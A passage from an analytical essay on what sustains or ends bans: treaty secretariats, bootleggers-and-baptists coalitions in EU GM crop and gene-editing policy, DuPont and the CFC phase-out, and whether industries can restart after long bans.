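The OPCW had to rebalance its work in July 2023, when the United States destroyed the last of the world's declared chemical weapons. For 26 years, much of its effort had gone into watching countries destroy their stockpiles. It still had chemical factories to inspect and the remains of Syria's weapons programme to investigate. The staff did not have to invent a reason for the organisation to continue, although the change looks like goal succession. The treaty had always covered industry as well as stockpiles, and member governments had voted in 2018 to let the staff identify who was behind chemical attacks.

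The test-ban commission is a stranger case because its treaty still lacks several required ratifications and has never come into force. Governments set up the commission in 1996 to prepare for the ban. It has since built more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which recorded all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. Its data also help with tsunami warnings, and marine biologists have used its underwater microphones to identify a population of pygmy blue whales.

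Those extra uses give governments reasons to keep paying even if they have doubts about the treaty. The United States has not ratified it but pays more than a fifth of the commission's budget. The commission is as large as it is partly because governments want to know about each other's weapons. Its staff may still help the ban by making tests harder to hide, but they can do little about a government willing to test openly.

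Strange's argument about pensions fits these two organisations badly. Both limit most professional staff to about seven years, so few people can build a whole career there, and both lose experienced inspectors and analysts as a result. If secretariats survived mainly because officials protected their own jobs, these two should be among the weaker ones.

The Seabed Authority would gain from the end of restrictions. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, nobody may mine the international seabed without a contract from the Authority. By mid-2025 it had issued about 30 contracts for exploration and none for commercial mining, because its members had not agreed on the rules. Dozens of them wanted a moratorium or a pause. The convention requires the Authority to organise mining for the benefit of humanity, and members must fund its administration only until it has enough income from other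 sources, such as payments from miners. A permanent ban would leave the staff with less to do and keep the Authority dependent on members' contributions.

Michael Lodge, the Authority's secretary-general until the end of 2024, argued publicly against a moratorium. In 2023 a German minister accused him of interfering in members' decisions about mining, which he denied. Members then elected a challenger, the Brazilian oceanographer Leticia Carvalho, which shows that governments could still replace a secretary-general they disliked.

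In April 2025, when the United States moved to license seabed mining on its own, Carvalho objected that this would violate international law. The secretariat had also opposed a moratorium. In both cases it was defending the Authority's mandate, which mining under the Authority's rules would fulfil. Mining outside those rules would make the Authority irrelevant. Supporters of a ban can count on a treaty's secretariat only where its mandate requires the ban.

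### Did the IWC's staff matter?

The whaling treaty was written partly to serve whalers, so it does not clearly commit the staff of the International Whaling Commission (IWC) to the moratorium. Their financial interests don't clearly favor the moratorium either. The IWC says governments' contributions depend on the size of their delegation, their ability to pay and any whaling they do. A return to commercial whaling would probably bring in more money, and the inspections that members have demanded would create jobs. A secretariat that cared only about growing might therefore prefer regulated whaling to no whaling.

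The staff also have less control over meetings than the general theory suggests. A small group of national commissioners, the Bureau, has handled much of the preparation since 2013. The scientific advice comes from a committee made up largely of government-nominated scientists. In 1993 its chair, the British biologist Philip Hammond, resigned because the IWC's member governments had not accepted the committee's unanimous advice on how to calculate catch limits for commercial whaling.

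The secretariat has also been unable to protect its own finances. Wildlife and Countryside Link's *Host Governments of Multilateral Environmental Agreements* describes a deficit budget and a decision to sell the Cambridge headquarters and replace it with about 2,000 square feet of rented offices. By June 2025 the secretariat's address was a first-floor suite on a business park outside the city. Members have agreed to pay more. The International Whaling Commission's *CO2443 Workplan action 2024 by Consensus* (2024) sets increases of 3% in both 2025 and 2026, and provisionally 5% in each of the next two years. Together these come to about 17% before inflation, which is some help but not much of an expansion.

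The staff probably contributed most by keeping the IWC running. If it had collapsed, as some governments feared in 2010, the zero catch limits might have ended too. By keeping the meetings, records and accounts in order, the staff may therefore have helped the moratorium indirectly. But members could have paid someone else to do this work.

The IWC's newer work on strandings, ship collisions and bycatch (the accidental capture of animals in fishing gear) might have given members more reason to keep the commission. Governments made the main decision to expand into this work when they voted 25 to 20 in 2003 to create a Conservation Committee. At Hobart in 2026 they passed a resolution on strandings as well as the one on ship collisions, and observers praised the IWC's contributions to science and conservation, as Alberts reports. This work is unlikely to run out, because fishing gear kills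 far more whales and dolphins than whalers do.

There is less evidence that the secretariat keeps members from leaving. Luxembourg and Laos are landlocked, so help with preventing ship strikes on whales is unlikely to explain their membership. They usually take opposite sides on whaling, and membership makes more sense as a way to influence votes. For the United States, the most important result of the 2024 meeting was a six-year extension of the limits for Native hunters, according to NOAA's *U.S. sees progress at International Whaling Commission meeting*. That is a strong reason to stay, but it comes from the IWC's original job of regulating whaling.

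Conservation work probably gives governments that already oppose whaling more reason to pay for membership than it gives others. In 2024 many of these governments objected to cuts in the Scientific Committee's budget, and the Netherlands offered an extra €20,000, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Yet unpaid contributions have been a recurring problem, and many members skip meetings. The new work also didn't stop Japan, which wanted the IWC to allow whaling, from leaving.

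Other organisations could take over some of this work if the IWC closed. In *Governance abhors a vacuum*, Dijkstra and colleagues (2023) found that other institutions had inherited legal arrangements or assets from 21 of the 26 defunct major international organisations they studied. The UN's shipping agency already deals with ship routes, so it could take on more of the work on collisions. The moratorium would be much harder to transfer, because governments would have to agree to it again.

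## Do competing industries defend bans?

Competing industries do defend bans, but they often want something narrower than the ban. European sellers of organic and GM-free food spent years defending restrictions on genetically modified (GM) crops. By the time the EU loosened those restrictions in 2026, many of these businesses were asking for labels, and the organic sector got a ban that covers only organic farms. The most important business support for phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals came from companies that made them.

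### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) gives the best-known explanation of why businesses support bans. The title refers to two groups that supported laws closing American bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they removed legal competition for the day.

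Yandle argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that a regulation lasts when both moral campaigners and firms that profit from it want it. The campaigners give politicians a respectable reason to support it, and the firms spend some of their expected profits on lobbying. Campaigners also watch for violations, so the firms don't have to police their competitors. But the two groups want different details, and a bootlegger, for example, wants the state to ban Sunday sales of alcohol but not Sunday drinking.

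Yandle's example of a simple ban comes from the American timber industry. In the early 1990s, courts and regulators closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers to protect the northern spotted owl. Weyerhaeuser, a timber company with its own forests, had to restrict logging on only 320,000 acres. Lumber prices rose sharply, and the Wall Street Journal credited the owl with helping to raise the company's quarterly earnings by 81%. Weyerhaeuser also employed biologists to look for owl habitat on land it did not own.

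It is easy to explain almost any regulation by pointing to firms that profit from it. Dudley, in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), reviewed the theory against experience in several US administrations and concluded that the pattern is universal. If so, finding a firm that profits from a ban is very weak evidence that the firm kept the ban in place.

Details of a law that help competing firms but do nothing for the moral cause would be better evidence of the firms' influence. In 1977, for example, Congress required costly scrubbers on all new coal-fired power plants, even those that burned clean coal. This removed much of the advantage of clean western coal and helped the mines that sold dirty eastern coal. Researchers could also check whether firms lobbied before the government decided, whether bans last longer in countries where the competing industry is larger, and whom the government follows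 when firms and campaigners disagree.

### Europe stops approving GM crops

European governments approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004. No law ordered this halt, so people called it a de facto moratorium. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would hold up approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. They had 30 of the 87 votes in the Council of member governments, where 26 were enough for a blocking minority. The European Commission could have approved crops without the Council's support, but it did not.

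Competing firms probably did little to start the moratorium. Europeans had lost confidence in food regulators after the mad cow disease outbreak and were receptive to campaigners. Many supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own brands to keep customers, not to damage a competitor. Germany's main GM-free trade association, VLOG, did not exist until 2010.

The economists Gregory Graff and David Zilberman have suggested that European pesticide makers may have had reason to favor slow approvals of GM crops. They lagged behind American companies in developing the crops and sold chemicals that some of those crops would replace. But several of these companies were also developing GM crops and lobbied openly for approvals.

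GM research declined quickly. A 2003 review by the Commission's Joint Research Centre found that notifications of GM field trials had fallen by 76% since 1998. In its survey, 61% of the private companies and institutes that responded had cancelled GM projects in the previous four years, mostly because of unclear rules and an uncertain market. The moratorium caused the unclear rules but only some of the market uncertainty, since shoppers might have rejected GM food anyway.

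The EU adopted the labelling and tracing rules in 2003 and resumed approvals the next year, mostly for imports. Since then it has approved only one new GM crop for European farmers to grow, a starch potato called Amflora, in 2010. Its developer, the German chemical company BASF, stopped developing GM crops for the European market in 2012. BASF moved the headquarters of its plant science business to North Carolina and cut about 140 jobs in Europe. A year later the American seed company Monsanto said it would withdraw most of its applications to grow GM crops in the EU.

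In 2015 the EU let member states ban farmers from growing an approved GM crop for reasons other than safety, such as farming policy. Seventeen countries opted out for their whole territory, as did Wallonia, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The seed companies could have objected but did not, which suggests they no longer expected to sell much there.

The pattern of opt-outs only weakly supports the idea that organic farmers were responsible for them. Austria, which has an unusually large organic sector for its size, has been one of the firmest opponents of GM crops. But Spain, which also has one of the largest areas of organic farmland in the EU, grows most of the EU's GM maize.

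### Switzerland's renewals

Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing GM crops in November 2005, with 55.7% in favour. Parliament has since extended it five times, most recently to the end of 2030. Because the moratorium lapses unless parliament acts, its survival is better evidence of continuing political support than the survival of the whaling moratorium, which continues by default.

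Farmers are among the defenders of the Swiss ban on GM crops, although it applies to them. The Swiss Farmers' Union supported the 2005 proposal. Its members sell expensive food in a tariff-protected market, and being GM-free helps them justify the price. They also gave up very little, because companies had developed few GM crops suited to small Swiss farms.

The moratorium exempts research, but opposition has made field trials expensive. In *Government Regulation and Public Opposition Create High Additional Costs for Field Trials with GM Crops in Switzerland* (2011), Bernauer and colleagues calculated the extra costs of a Swiss trial of GM wheat. For every euro spent on research, the researchers and authorities spent another 78 cents on protecting the plants from vandals, 31 cents on biosafety and 17 cents on official supervision. At that rate, a trial with €1 million in research costs would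 cost €2.26 million in total.

The defenders are less united about gene editing. Switzerland's two biggest supermarket chains, Migros and Coop, have joined an association that wants the authorities to consider some gene-edited varieties separately from older GM crops. In 2025 the government proposed a special law for such plants, while parliament extended the moratorium.

### What GM-free businesses gain

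Organic food is now a large industry in Europe. Retail sales reached €58.7 billion in 2024, according to FiBL's *Europe's organic market sets another record in 2024, farmland stable* (2026). Fruit Today's *Organic consumption grows by 4.1% in Europe in 2024* attributes €49.5 billion of that to the EU.

The restrictions on GM crops probably explain little of this growth. Organic farmland worldwide grew from 15 million hectares in 2000 to 98.9 million in 2024, according to FiBL's German-language summary of the same yearbook (2026). Farmers also grow GM crops in the three countries with the most organic farmland (Australia, India and Argentina), so organic farming can evidently expand without a ban on its competitors.

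The GM-free label is more closely tied to the GM rules. Germans spent €18.1 billion on food with VLOG's "Ohne Gentechnik" ("without genetic engineering") seal in 2025, according to VLOG's *"Ohne Gentechnik" market grows to over 18 billion euros*, up from €12.6 billion in 2020, according to the campaign site GMWatch. Spending rose 44% in those five years, but most of the increase was inflation, because German food prices rose by roughly a third.

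Dairy products, poultry and eggs make up almost 99% of the seal's sales because of a gap in the labelling rules. Since 2004 the EU has required labels on food made from GM crops, but not on milk, meat or eggs from animals that ate them. Food companies largely stopped selling products that would need the label, while farmers kept importing GM soya for their animals. Shoppers who wanted to avoid products from animals given GM feed therefore needed a voluntary seal.

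A complete ban on GM feed would be bad for a business that charges a premium for GM-free products. Suppose a dairy spends an extra 2 cents a litre on GM-free feed and charges an extra 5 cents for its milk, making an additional 3 cents a litre. If the government banned GM feed, every dairy would have to buy the more expensive kind, and shoppers would have no reason to pay this dairy more for its GM-free seal.

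### The 2026 law on gene editing

Gene editing lets breeders change a plant's DNA at a chosen place, often without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the existing GM rules. Confédération paysanne, a French small farmers' union, had brought the case with other groups, so the defenders of an old restriction succeeded in extending it to a new technology.

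The EU partly reversed this in June 2026. The new regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), divides gene-edited plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants whose changes could also occur naturally or through conventional breeding, and these are exempt from the GM rules once the authorities confirm that they qualify. Category 2 covers plants with more complicated changes, which still require authorisation, tracing and labels. Member states can continue to ban farmers from growing category 2 crops.

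According to Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026), category 1 allows breeders to insert or substitute up to 20 DNA letters at a time, at no more than three places in a sequence that encodes a protein. They may also delete sequences of any length, or insert sequences longer than 20 letters from plants they could have crossed conventionally.

The law took effect on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. Until then, the old rules still cover gene-edited plants. After that, they will continue to cover gene-edited animals and microorganisms, as well as crops with genes from species they could not breed with. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, count the omission of animals and microorganisms among the reform's limitations.

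### Why the rules loosened

The EU loosened its gene editing rules despite opposition from both people who objected on principle and businesses that benefited from the restrictions. In September 2024, more than 370 food companies and retailers from 16 countries asked agriculture ministers for labelling and fair competition, according to AgNavigator's *EU food industry pushes for transparency in gene editing regulations* (2024). In May 2026, the supermarket group Rewe, the drugstore chain dm and several organic retailers joined VLOG in a letter to members of the European Parliament, *New Genomic Techniques* (2026). They asked for labels, tracing and limits on patents, but not for a ban.

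Businesses and campaigners seem to have worked closely together. Friends of the Earth Europe, the organic federation IFOAM and the European Non-GMO Industry Association signed another letter, *Joint letter to ENVI MEPS Committee vote on May 5* (2026). Its closing appeal matches the retailers' almost word for word, except that the retailers added themselves and food processors to the list of those needing protection.

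They had some success at first. In 2024 the Parliament voted for labels, tracing and restrictions on patents. It then gave up most of these measures in negotiations with the member governments and accepted the result in June 2026.

They probably lost partly because much of the farming and food industry opposed them. In April 2025, 27 associations representing millions of farmers and thousands of businesses rejected mandatory labels because of the costs, the difficulty of enforcement and the risk to trade (ISAAA, *27 EU Agri-food Value Chain Partners Sign Joint Position Paper*, 2025). A coalition of 30 later welcomed the law (ISAAA, *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation*, 2026). The restrictions had driven GM research out of Europe, but the restrained industry could still fight because seed companies continued to earn money elsewhere and many European farmers wanted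 their newer products.

Gene editing also made the old rules harder to defend. Laboratories can usually detect a gene from another species, but they often cannot tell an edited plant from one that gained the same mutation by chance. Officials would have struggled to enforce labels on food that no test could check. Supporters of gene editing could also point to potatoes that resist blight and need less fungicide, which gave them an environmental argument of their own.

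Gene editing weakened the European organic producers' alliance by giving their opponents a product less open to the usual objections to GM crops. Yandle had also expected new technology to upset such alliances, but because protected firms might be left with an obsolete product and ask for deregulation, which the organic producers did not do.

The exceptions in the law show that campaigners' objections still counted. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide cannot enter category 1, however small the genetic change. According to the regulation itself, herbicide-tolerant crops can cause resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique", yet it adds no such restriction for conventionally bred ones. The exclusion addresses the campaigners' long-standing complaint about pesticides but does little for the profits of organic or GM-free firms.

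### Who held out and who settled

Most of the campaign groups still opposed deregulating plants made with new genomic techniques (NGTs) when the European Parliament approved it. Friends of the Earth called the vote "a dark day for European citizens" in a statement that EUbusiness published as *New GMOs* (2026). ARCHE NOAH, an Austrian seed-saving group, objected above all to the lack of limits on patents in its statement *NGT Vote* (2026). The small farmers' federation European Coordination Via Campesina said its struggle would continue in *European Parliament approves the deregulation of GMO-NGT plants* (2026).

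The organic sector also criticised the law, but the law includes some protections for it. Organic farmers may not use either category of gene-edited plant, and companies must label category 1 seed so that farmers can avoid it. IFOAM called these rules important safeguards, according to Natural Newsdesk's *Europe's organic sector sounds seed sovereignty warning* (2026). Unintentional traces of category 1 plants also do not count as a breach of organic rules.

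Yandle's theory would predict this kind of detail. A ban within organic farming preserves a difference between organic food and everything else, and it stops one organic grower from using a blight-resistant potato to undercut another, but it doesn't keep gene-edited plants out of the countryside. The organic sector may also have wanted the exclusion on principle, because many of its members regard gene editing as incompatible with organic farming.

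The exclusion could be temporary, because the regulation forbids category 1 plants in organic farming only until the EU has given the question "further consideration". The Commission must also report on what producers and consumers think of the ban, according to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). If gene-edited varieties become much better than the alternatives, some organic growers may want them.

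The owners of GM-free seals lost the argument over mandatory labels for category 1 food, but they expect more business as a result. ARGE Gentechnik-frei's *„Ohne Gentechnik hergestellt“ und Bio künftig noch wichtiger für Transparenz und Wahlfreiheit* (2026), from Austria's GM-free association, condemns the new EU law and predicts that the association's seal will become more important. VLOG's *New EU rules* (2026) says much the same. VLOG had previously suggested that its dairy, poultry and egg sales had little room left to grow. Its 2026 market brochure points out that, with the mandatory labels gone, the seal could become useful on bread, potatoes and other vegetables.

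These associations were therefore lobbying against a change that might help their seals. They may have done so out of conviction, concern about cost, or both. VLOG complains that the new rules shift the burden of keeping food GM-free from seed companies to food producers. A bigger market does little for its members if checking every supplier costs them more than they gain.

The restrictions could still be challenged in court, and in June ARGE Gentechnik-frei reported that some member states were considering it. National courts can also refer questions about the law to the Court of Justice later, as happened in the 2018 case. Meanwhile, the European Non-GMO Industry Association has turned to detection, certification and keeping crops separate, according to GMWatch's *Reactions to EU deregulation of new GMOs* (2026).

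### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's supply. It promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they were harmful, but it opposed regulation in the meantime.

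The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. DuPont looked for substitutes in the late 1970s, then largely stopped around 1980 as the threat of further regulation faded. It had found some promising chemicals, but they would have cost several times as much as CFCs, and customers had no reason to buy them.

In September 1986 DuPont endorsed international limits on CFCs. A year later, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman refused three senators' request to stop production. Later that month, after an international scientific panel linked CFCs to ozone loss well beyond Antarctica, the company announced that it would phase them out.

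Historians disagree about whether profit or regulation motivated DuPont first. Maxwell and Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), argue that the company saw a commercial opportunity. CFCs were a low-margin product that many firms could make. The substitutes took more expertise to make and would sell at higher prices, but only if governments restricted CFCs. Some European producers suspected at the time that DuPont already had substitutes ready.

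Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) casts doubt on this account. DuPont had cut back its research, so in 1986 it had no secret substitute for CFCs and would have to make large, risky investments. It also had reason to expect that the United States would regulate CFCs alone if other countries did not join, whereas an international agreement would at least bind its foreign competitors.

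The timing suggests that regulation was the initial cause. If DuPont had wanted a ban to gain new sales, it should have campaigned for one in the early 1980s, when it already knew of possible substitutes. Instead it lobbied against a ban and shelved its research on substitutes. The profit motive better explains why DuPont accepted the phase-out so readily once it looked likely. CFCs earned the company about $600 million a year, only about 2% of its revenue, so it would survive the loss even if the substitutes failed.

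Profit seems to have played a larger part the next time. Many of the replacements, called HFCs, spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, and in 2016 governments agreed in Kigali to phase them down as well. Chemours, which had taken over DuPont's refrigerant business, and its competitor Honeywell supported the agreement. By then, both held patents on the next generation of refrigerants.

### When competitors will defend a ban

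A competing firm has the strongest reason to defend a ban if its customers would buy the banned product instead if it were legal. DuPont was in this position with its new refrigerants, because few customers would have paid for them while CFCs were legal. Whale-watching companies have a weaker reason to defend the whaling ban, because tourists don't choose between whale-watching trips and whale meat.

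The ban also has to raise the price the firm can charge. When officials closed federal forests, Weyerhaeuser could sell its own timber for more. A ban on GM crops gives a farmer no such advantage over other farmers bound by it, though it may let all of them charge more than foreign producers. Businesses that earn a premium for being different, such as GM-free dairies, do better under a rule that lets shoppers tell them apart from competitors than under a ban.

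Finally, the firms have to be organised. A few large chemical companies can act together more easily than thousands of small farms, some of which will leave the lobbying to others. Europe's organic and GM-free businesses overcame this problem through their trade associations, but they still faced larger associations on the other side. Supermarkets joined the organic and GM-free businesses, but most large chains also sell ordinary food and could adapt to either outcome.

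Firms that meet all three conditions can still be unreliable allies for campaigners, because they will settle for any rule that protects their income. A government that wants to relax a ban can exploit this by offering them an exemption or a label. Such an offer would not have satisfied Friends of the Earth, because exempting organic farms would not keep gene-edited plants out of the surrounding fields.

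## Can an industry be restarted after a long ban?

An industry can usually restart after a long ban if someone will pay for it, but the firms that used to run it often don't want to return. Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out in 2025, but the company that ran the reactors said it had other plans. New Zealand reopened its seas to oil and gas exploration the same year, and the first new permit went to a private Australian company.

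How hard it is to restart an industry depends on what it has lost. Equipment is the easiest loss to price, because an owner can get a quote for a new ship or drilling rig. Suppliers and licences are harder to replace, because the owner has to persuade other companies to reopen production lines and regulators to issue new permits. Tacit knowledge may be harder still, since people mostly learn it by working beside someone who already has it.

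An industry can keep its machines and some experienced staff and still struggle to restart. In the Financial Times' *How economies forget*, César Hidalgo of the Toulouse School of Economics describes the rescue of Polaroid's last film factory, which was about to close in 2008. The Austrian entrepreneur Florian Kaps bought the plant and kept a small crew of experienced staff. Even with the original machines, the new company took years to make good colour film again. Suppliers had stopped making some of the chemicals, so the staff had to develop new recipes. Abashiri's whalers were worse off in 2019, as they had no boats and no young recruits.

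### Can people forget how to make something?

The best-known argument that a technology can disappear concerns nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that designing them depends on skills that people pass on in person. If the designers stopped work and trained no successors, their skills would be lost when they died, even though the physics would remain in textbooks. Anyone who wanted the weapons again would have to reinvent part of what the designers knew.

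Part of the two sociologists' evidence comes from countries that tried to copy the American atomic bomb. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their research, notes that a spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of an American bomb in 1945. Soviet scientists, with Stalin's full support, took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the original project.

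MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed designers at two American weapons laboratories, who insisted that their computer programs did not remove the need for human judgement. The United States then had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling as people retired. The designers probably knew better than anyone how much their work depended on judgement, but the end of the Cold War had put their jobs in doubt, which gave them a reason to stress how hard they would be to replace.

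The Soviet example is weaker than it first appears, because it is hard to say how much of the four years went on recovering skills. As MacKenzie and Spinardi mention, the country also had to build a new industry to produce the nuclear material, and it did so amid the damage of the Second World War.

Another objection is that the copying worked. If reinventing a technology takes about as long as inventing it did, a ban that destroys the know-how delays the technology's return by some years. The second inventors would also know from the start that it can be done. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts might make a crude weapon fairly quickly. Losing tacit knowledge may therefore damage an industry's best work much more than its basic abilities.

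Most bans leave some practitioners at work, although the argument also assumes that they stop everywhere. Norwegians kept hunting whales while most other countries had stopped, and French engineers kept running reactors while Germany closed its own. A country that lifts a ban can hire these practitioners or send its own staff to learn from them. A worldwide ban should therefore destroy more know-how than a national ban of the same length.

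Even a partial ban can erode a skill if it stops people from practicing it. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought a ban on nuclear tests could cause weapons designers to lose knowledge, even if governments kept their weapons.

### How quickly do organisations forget?

Economists measure forgetting by looking at learning. Workers who build ships or aircraft usually need fewer hours for each one as they gain experience. If experience from last month saves more hours than experience from two years ago, the organisation seems to be forgetting. A common model is:

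experience this month = (1 − *d*) × experience last month + units built last month

Here *d* is the share of its experience that the organisation loses each month. If production stops, the organisation gains no new experience, and what it has shrinks by that same percentage every month.

Estimates of *d* vary widely. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated in 1990 that American shipyards building Liberty ships, the mass-produced cargo ships of the Second World War, lost about 25% of their production know-how each month. In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), the economist Lanier Benkard estimated a monthly loss of about 4% for Lockheed's L-1011 airliner, which took more labour per plane after the company cut production in the 1970s.

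Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-estimated the rate of forgetting in wartime shipbuilding using better records from the US National Archives. The new estimates were far lower than the earlier ones, and the true rate "may well be zero". Hidalgo gives Thompson's range as 3% to 6% a month but doesn't mention that the rate might be zero.

The differences between these rates become very large over the length of a typical ban:

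| Forgotten each month | Experience left after one year | Experience left after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 3% | 69% | 2.6% |
| 4% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 6% | 48% | 0.06% |
| 25% | 3% | Practically none |

If a shipyard that had built 100 ships lost 4% of its remaining experience each month, it would have less than one ship's worth left after ten idle years.

That is less disastrous than the percentages suggest. Suppose each doubling of experience cuts the labour needed for a ship by 20%, a common rule of thumb. The first ship then takes about 4.4 times as much labour as the hundredth:

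100^0.32 ≈ 4.4

The exponent of 0.32 corresponds to a 20% saving each time cumulative output doubles. The yard could still build ships, but the early ones would be expensive, and it would have to build roughly another 100 to get back to its old costs. A government that urgently wanted the early ships might pay the extra cost, but a company selling whale meat in a weak market could not pass it on to its customers.

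The ten-year figures extrapolate far beyond the evidence, which comes from factories that were operating. People may forget details within months but remember the basics of a trade for decades. If so, the loss of knowledge would slow after the first year or two, but it could speed up again when experienced workers retire.

Some of what economists have called forgetting may have had other causes. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement 2011) describes research by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski on the L-1011 and a rival airliner, the MD-80. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed the MD-80's costs for its manufacturer in the 1980s. The three found that its costs rose slightly just before and after strikes, then quickly returned to normal. During the strikes, managers had taken the assembly workers' places on the line and so kept their own knowledge fresh.

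When the three economists then accounted for strikes, parts shortages, and airlines' demands for spares from unfinished planes, forgetting explained much less of the rise in costs. Some of the extra hours came from workers waiting for parts.

Gains from new equipment can also be mistaken for gains in skill. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found that estimates of the yards' learning changed after accounting for their investment in new equipment. The yards had also achieved some of the measured improvement by letting quality fall. Part of what looks like forgetting after a ban could therefore be due to the industry having scrapped its machines.

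These corrections are reassuring for an industry that stops for a few months, but less so for one banned for ten years, when managers leave along with the workers and parts suppliers may go out of business. Whether the industry has lost suppliers or skills still matters for a restart, because a large enough order may bring back a supplier, while rebuilding a skill takes people and time to practise.

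The American space programme gives a rough idea of what it costs to restart an industry. The United States retired its space shuttle in 2011 and relied on Russian capsules to carry its astronauts for nearly ten years. According to Hidalgo, it had to spend billions on contracts with SpaceX and Boeing to regain the ability to launch them itself, and a 2019 audit found the work about two years late. No ban was involved, but the government had already promised to be the customer, an advantage few banned industries have.

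### Germany's nuclear operators

Germany's experience shows that a ban can become permanent before anyone has had time to lose the skills needed for a restart. In 2010, after heavy lobbying by the operators, the government extended the lives of the country's 17 reactors by an average of 12 years. On 14 March 2011, three days after the Fukushima accident began in Japan, Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended the extension for three months. The authorities ordered the seven oldest reactors to shut down, and an eighth was already out of service. None of those eight produced power again. On 30 June parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close the remaining nine by the end of 2022.

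The three-month shutdown did almost no damage to the reactors or their crews, but it made closure the default. After March, the reactors would stay closed unless the government let them reopen, in front of voters who had just watched the accident on television.

Even an unlawful shutdown can become permanent. In 2013 a court in Hesse ruled that the state had unlawfully closed the power company RWE's Biblis nuclear plant. By then the phase-out law had ended the plant's right to operate, so RWE could use the ruling to claim damages but not to restart the reactors.

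The operators increasingly fought over money. In 2016 Germany's constitutional court ruled that they were entitled to compensation for some of their losses. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion, and they dropped their lawsuits. The operators had also paid around €24 billion into a public fund for nuclear waste in 2017, and in return the state took over the risk that storing the waste would cost more.

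Compensation can end a company's opposition even when it covers only a small part of the loss. Suppose an operator would earn 1,000 from a restart but thinks it has only a 10% chance of getting one, and that lobbying and keeping the plant ready would cost 40. Holding out is worth 60 on average, so the operator should accept a payment of 70 to give up. The payments to Japan's large coastal whaling companies may have worked this way.

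The German companies also turned to other businesses. RWE invested heavily in wind and solar power, while E.ON gave up most of its power generation to concentrate on networks and customers. By the time the last three reactors closed in April 2023, they no longer depended on nuclear power for their future.

In Germany's 2025 election campaign, Merkel's old party, the Christian Democrats, proposed examining whether the most recently closed reactors could restart. The operators showed no interest and pointed out that they were already dismantling the reactors. In October 2025, demolition crews blew up the two cooling towers at Gundremmingen, where the plant's last reactor had closed less than four years earlier.

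Coate and Morris's model explains the operators' change of mind quite well. In 2010 they had working reactors and stood to profit from every extra year of operation. By 2025 they would have had to pay to rebuild, hire and train staff, and obtain new licences, and the next government might close the reactors again. Their refusal shows only that reversing the phase-out had become a poor investment, not that they agreed with it.

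Japan also shut down its reactors after Fukushima, but its power companies maintained many of them and kept asking for permission to restart. The first restarted in 2015, and 14 had restarted by the end of 2025. Japan had no phase-out law like Germany's, so its companies had more reason to wait. Giving up the reactors would also have hurt them more, because Japan imports most of its other fuel.

### Belgium's repeal

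Belgium passed a law in 2003 that banned new nuclear power stations and required existing reactors to close after 40 years. The operator, a subsidiary of the French energy company Engie, stopped preparing to run them for longer in 2020 because it had waited too long for a decision. In March 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the government decided it wanted to keep two of the reactors running until 2035.

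The government was now trying to persuade the company, a reversal of their usual roles, and Engie got good terms. The state agreed to own half of the business running the two reactors. It also agreed to take responsibility for Engie's nuclear waste in return for a fixed payment from the company of about €15 billion.

In May 2025 the Belgian parliament voted 102 to eight, with 31 abstentions, to repeal the phase-out, removing both the closing dates and the ban on new reactors. Engie responded that nuclear power was no longer part of its strategy and that it did not plan to extend the life of any more reactors. Two other reactors closed that autumn, although the law no longer required them to.

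The repeal still helped by allowing another owner to invest. But a government can't make a private company want to run a reactor, so the realistic choices were to find a new operator, offer Engie much better terms or have the state take over. All three would require public money or guarantees, which the vote did not provide.

### New Zealand reopens its seas

New Zealand's oil and gas industry was in a much better position to return because the ban had never shut it down. In 2018 Jacinda Ardern's government stopped issuing new offshore exploration permits. Companies could keep working under their existing permits and still apply for new ones on land in Taranaki, the main producing region. They therefore kept their producing fields, many of their staff and a trade association that could campaign for repeal.

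On 31 July 2025, Parliament voted to lift the ban, according to the IEA's *Crown Minerals (Petroleum) Amendment Act 2018*. The government also let companies propose areas to explore at any time, alongside its yearly tenders, and set aside NZ$200 million to co-invest in new gas projects (RNZ, 2025). A public stake might reassure private investors, because a government that owned part of a gas field would lose money if it restored the ban.

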